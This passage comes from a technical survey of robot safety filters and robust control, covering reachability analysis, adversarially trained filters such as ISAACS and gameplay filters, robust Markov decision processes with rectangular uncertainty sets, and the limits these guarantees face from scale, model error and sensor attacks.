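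A safety filter uses this result to supervise any other policy. It allows an action if the worst push would still leave the state within 5, and otherwise applies a safe action. At x = 4, the policy u = −0.3x gives −1.2, which the filter accepts. At x = 5, the policy gives −1.5, which the filter replaces with −2. The original policy doesn't need to be robust, because the filter overrides it only near the boundary.

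Finding the safe set usually means calculating V on a grid. With 100 points per variable, a plant with five state variables needs 10 billion grid points, and one with 36 needs 10⁷². *Gameplay Filters* (Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) puts the practical limit at five or six variables, while an accurate drone model needs 12 and a walking robot needs 30 to 50.

### Learned versions of the game

Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac (2022), in *ISAACS*, replace the grid with two neural networks that play the game against each other in simulation, one trying to stay safe and the other trying to cause a failure. This is adversarial training, and it proves nothing by itself. The proof comes from a separate check while the robot is running:

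1. Simulate the action that the robot's ordinary policy proposes, followed by the learned safety policy.
2. Calculate sets that contain every state the allowed disturbances could produce along the way.
3. If none of the sets touches an obstacle, carry out the proposed action. Otherwise, follow the safety plan from the last check that succeeded.

The guarantee holds even if the learned policy is poor, although the filter would then reject more actions. Hsu and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated race car with five state variables, few enough to calculate the worst disturbance numerically. The filter had no safety violations under that disturbance, but using the learned networks without the check led to some.

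With this check, according to Nguyen and colleagues, the filter overrode the car's ordinary policy about five times as often as the least restrictive filter would have, so they dropped the sets. Their gameplay filter instead simulates a single match between the learned safety policy and the learned adversary, and accepts the proposed action if the safety policy wins. This is fast enough for a four-legged robot with 36 state variables and 12 motor commands, and it protected two real robots against tugging and terrain that the simulator hadn't modelled.

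A strategy that beats the worst opponent also beats every other, but a trained adversary may not be the worst opponent. Beating it shows only that one more attack failed, so the gameplay filter gives up the proof in order to scale. *MAGICS* (2024) improves the training with a proof that the two players converge to an equilibrium, but only a local one. The adversary can't do better there by changing its strategy slightly, but it might with a completely different strategy.

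The newest systems still use this approach. The safety policies in *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) use MAGICS for a game in which robots with 62-dimensional observations compete to reach a goal. *Winning a Won Game* (2026) applies a learned filter to a four-legged robot jumping a 25 cm gap while a trained adversary pushes its body with up to 30 newtons in simulation. Even a perfect solution to such a game guarantees only what its designers wrote into its objective. An older type of filter often got the robot across but let it fall while landing, because its definition of success ended at the far side. The new filter also requires the robot to stay safe after landing, and it succeeded much more often.

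### When the adversary changes the probabilities

A robust Markov decision process lets the adversary choose the plant's transition probabilities from a set of allowed models. The guarantee depends on whether the adversary must choose one model for the whole run or can choose again at every visit to a state.

Wang and colleagues show the difference with a small game. In the starting state, the controller chooses between two actions. One leads to a good state worth 1 and the other to a bad state worth −1, and the plant then returns to the start. Action A leads to the good state in the first model, and action B does in the second.

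If the adversary has to keep one model, the controller can try an action at random, then repeat it if it was good and switch if it was bad. With a discount factor of 0.9, this earns an average of 3.84. If the adversary can choose the model again each time, past results don't help and the best guarantee is 0. Standard dynamic programming, which works out the value of each state from the values of the next ones, gives 0 in both cases.

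Dynamic programming needs the allowed set of models to be rectangular, which means that the adversary's choice in one state doesn't restrict its choices in others. Two versions are common. In an SA-rectangular set, the adversary chooses separately for every pair of state and action, as if it saw the action first. In an S-rectangular set, it chooses separately for each state, but its choices for different actions in that state may be linked. The small game is S-rectangular because making action A good makes action B bad.

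Wang and colleagues work through 36 cases. Each player may use the whole history, only the time and current state, or only the current state. The adversary may also know the current action, subject to the limits above. The table shows when dynamic programming gives the best reward the controller can guarantee.

| Allowed models | Controller | Cases where it is exact | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
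| SA-rectangular | Randomised or deterministic | 9 of 9 | Nowhere |
| S-rectangular, mixtures allowed | Randomised | 9 of 9 | Nowhere |
| S-rectangular, mixtures not allowed | Randomised | 7 of 9 | The adversary keeps one rule, and the controller can use time or history |
| S-rectangular, with or without mixtures | Deterministic | 6 of 9 | The controller can use more of the past than the adversary can |

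Mixing models can leave the controller with nothing useful to learn. If the adversary in the small game mixes the two models equally, both actions lead to the good state half the time, so the controller can't do better than 0, even if the adversary never changes the mixture.

The failures in the last row have a different cause. A deterministic controller can't generate randomness, but if it remembers a random event from early in the run, it can use that event as a source of randomness. An adversary without memory doesn't know how the event turned out. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, with a discount factor of 0.9, this raises the guaranteed reward from −3.84, the value given by dynamic programming, to 0.

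None of the failures involves an adversary that uses the whole history, so dynamic programming is exact against the strongest reacting adversary in this family, whatever the controller remembers. Against weaker adversaries, it may underestimate but never overestimates what the controller can guarantee. The policy it computes is therefore safe against them, though perhaps too cautious.

If the adversary keeps the same model throughout, a controller can do better by learning. Wang and colleagues propose exploring for about 1/√(1 − γ) steps, where γ is the discount factor, and then using the best policy for the model estimated from that exploration. With γ = 0.9999, this is about 100 steps. As γ approaches 1, the average loss per step compared with the best possible policy approaches zero, provided that the controller can get from any state to any other under every allowed model. This guarantee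 doesn't cover adversaries that react, because an adversary that can change its model could behave one way during the exploration and another way afterwards.

### Caution, scale and wrong models

A common objection to SA-rectangular sets, as in the warehouse example, is that they let the plant respond implausibly to each action. A floor could be slippery when a robot turns and sticky when it brakes. Linking the choices across all states would be more realistic, but dynamic programming would then generally fail. S-rectangular sets are a compromise, since they allow links only between actions in the same state. The objection is weaker when the adversary is a person, because an intruder who controls the motor commands can respond differently to turning and braking.

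Scaling these guarantees is a harder problem. The firmest ones in these works apply to a pole on a cart, a car with five state variables and games with a handful of states. Smoothing can handle images because it treats the policy as a black box, but its guarantees hold only for small perturbation budgets and short runs. ISAACS suggests a way to scale up, in which a large learned policy proposes a plan and a smaller, separate calculation proves it safe. For now, that calculation is either too cautious or too slow for a walking robot.

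All of these guarantees also depend on the adversary staying within the modelled limits. A filter designed for pushes of up to 30 newtons gives no guarantee against a push of 100 newtons. To also cover modelling errors, engineers need a reliable estimate of their size. The *Verification* paper estimated them from 100 short simulated runs and obtained nearly the same certificate as with the true linearised model. Its error limit came from repeatedly resampling the data, so it probably, but not certainly, covered the true error.

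When the model is a neural network, its errors may be largest where safety matters most. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy warn in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* that filters built on learned world models can classify unfamiliar, risky situations as safe, and they propose filters that account for the model's uncertainty. A reacting adversary makes the problem worse because it can steer the plant toward such situations.

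The adversary may also attack a filter's sensors. Nguyen and colleagues assume that the robot estimates its own state fairly accurately. A designer can allow for moderate errors by enlarging the set of failure states and the range of disturbances. They describe larger errors, such as those from faulty sensors, as a subject of ongoing research. An intruder who falsifies the robot's readings could make the filter approve an action that leads to a fall. Smoothing covers false readings but not pushes on the robot's body. The *Verification* proof can cover both at once because its disturbance can enter both the plant and the sensor, but only for a plant that is close to linear.
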